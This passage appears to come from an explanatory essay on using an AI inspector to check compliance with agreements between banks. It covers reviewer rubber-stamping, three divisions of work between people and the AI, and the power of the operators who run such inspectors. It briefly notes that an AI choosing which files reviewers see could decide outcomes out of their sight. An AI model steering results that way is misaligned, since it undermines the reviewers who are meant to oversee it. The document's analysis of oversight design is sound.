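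Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, as the adjudicator in an appeal does. This reduces over-reliance on the AI, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations from the AI also reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but they can otherwise increase it. The inspector should therefore point to a login record that the reviewer can check in a minute, without adding a persuasive paragraph about what the record means.

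The banks can look for rubber-stamping among the people who sign verdicts just as they do among loan officers. If a proper review takes 72 hours, one full-time reviewer can do about 24 a year. Someone who signs 400 has about four hours for each and can't be reading the files properly. The banks could also check whether reviewers opened the files, whether they disagree with the inspector as often as colleagues who haven't seen its answer, and whether those who disagree keep getting work.

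Suppose the inspector falsely accuses 5 per cent of honest banks, and reviewers spot 90 per cent of false accusations when they read the files. If they sign 93 per cent of accusations without reading the files, the false alarm rate falls only to 4.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent if they sign 20 per cent unread. A neutral body could check whether reviewers were reading the files by adding some deliberately wrong verdicts to the queue.

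Reviewers also need to understand what they sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a test called tracing, which a system passes if its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is responsible only in name doesn't meet that standard. Penttinen similarly argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that workers who remain accountable for a task they no longer understand can't respond if the automation fails. If reviewers sign a wrong verdict they don't understand, Bank A can hold them responsible, but nobody will be able to correct it.

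### Three ways to divide the work

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, and people who only set its goals and review overall results. The banks have a similar range of choices.

| Arrangement | What people do | Human reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI selects files | Read the files and reach the verdict | 1,800 hours a year for 600 files | The AI may leave out the files that matter |
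| People confirm AI findings | Check each accusation before it counts | 72 hours per accusation | Reviewers may defer, and nobody checks clean verdicts |
| AI verdict with an automatic penalty | Set the rules and review yearly totals | Almost none | A wrongly accused bank pays before anyone looks |

In the first arrangement people make the judgement, but the AI could still decide the outcome by choosing what they see, as a lending AI does when it sorts applications into queues. The banks could reduce this risk by mixing 300 files the AI chose with 300 drawn at random and having people read them all. If the readers found delegated loans among the random files the AI had passed over, the banks would know it was missing some. The readers would also get regular practice.

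Reading 600 files a year at three hours each would occupy about one full-time person. Even at $100 an hour, this would cost $180,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of the $10 million that each bank gains from the agreement. Secrecy is a larger problem, because the reader would learn Bank A's prices and need the same restrictions as a member of a clean team.

The second arrangement exposes fewer files to people and needs far less of their time. In the earlier example of 1,000 banks, an inspector flagged 125 and cleared 875. Reviewing every accusation would take 9,000 hours, or about five people for all 1,000 banks. This could protect many of the 45 honest banks among those flagged, but would not catch the 20 cheats among those cleared. The reviewers would also need to read some cleared cases, without knowing which cases the inspector had flagged.

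With automatic penalties, there is no human reviewer to bribe or intimidate, a bank can't delay payment by arguing, and no person learns its secrets. But this arrangement comes closest to the delegation the banks meant to prevent, because an AI decides who broke the rule and who pays. An honest bank would have to pay after every false alarm, and nobody could stop a payment that was obviously a mistake. The harm could be far greater between states. If two governments agreed to restart suspended AI programmes automatically after an adverse verdict, a misread email could set off a race.

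For a large fine, the banks would do best with the first arrangement, or with the second if they can't let a person read so many files. They could leave small, reversible charges to the AI, such as a fee for handing over records late. They should expect pressure to move down the table over time, because each step saves money and the inspector's mistakes may be rare enough to make human readers look wasteful. A contract could fix a minimum number of human readings for its whole term, so that neither bank can reduce that number after a few quiet years.

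### Who controls a widely used inspector

An operator that served hundreds of organisations would have power that no single auditor has. If it failed to keep their records secret, it could expose the prices of a whole industry, whereas a dishonest consultant on a clean team exposes one deal. Even an operator that couldn't read the files would usually control updates to the inspector. If an update raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the inspector would wrongly accuse 45 more of 900 honest banks in the same year, and a bank might not know that others had the same problem.

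Someone who could secretly influence the inspector's verdicts could threaten a bank with a bad one, and a government could order the operator to add its own questions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to restrain another can leave people more dependent on the one doing the restraining. In their example, a state that shares out wealth produced by AI would protect citizens' incomes but also gain economic power over them. An inspector that restrained every bank could similarly leave the banks and their regulators dependent on whoever ran it.

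Having several competing operators would limit that dependence, especially if no operator could inspect more than a set share of an industry. Each could publish how many verdicts of each kind it issued and how many of those verdicts human reviewers overturned, so that outsiders could spot a sudden change. The banks would also have to approve each update before it affected them, which would slow repairs.

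A well-controlled inspector can still enforce a bad rule. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are often tempted to undercut each other, and confidential inspections would help them catch anyone who did. Their agreement wouldn't have to mention a minimum price. For example, banks could agree that a person must approve every loan with a margin below 3 per cent, and each give that job to one overworked manager. Borrowers would then rarely get a cheaper loan, but the rule would look like a way to keep people in charge, and the inspector could truthfully report every quarter that the banks were complying.

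Forethought warns that coordination tools could help crime rings and coup plotters as well as companies colluding on prices, and that groups with earlier or better access to the tools could gain power over others. An inspector's operator could refuse to enforce any agreement that the parties hadn't shown to a competition authority. This would stop some collusion, but companies determined to hide an agreement could download an open-weight model and run their own inspector.
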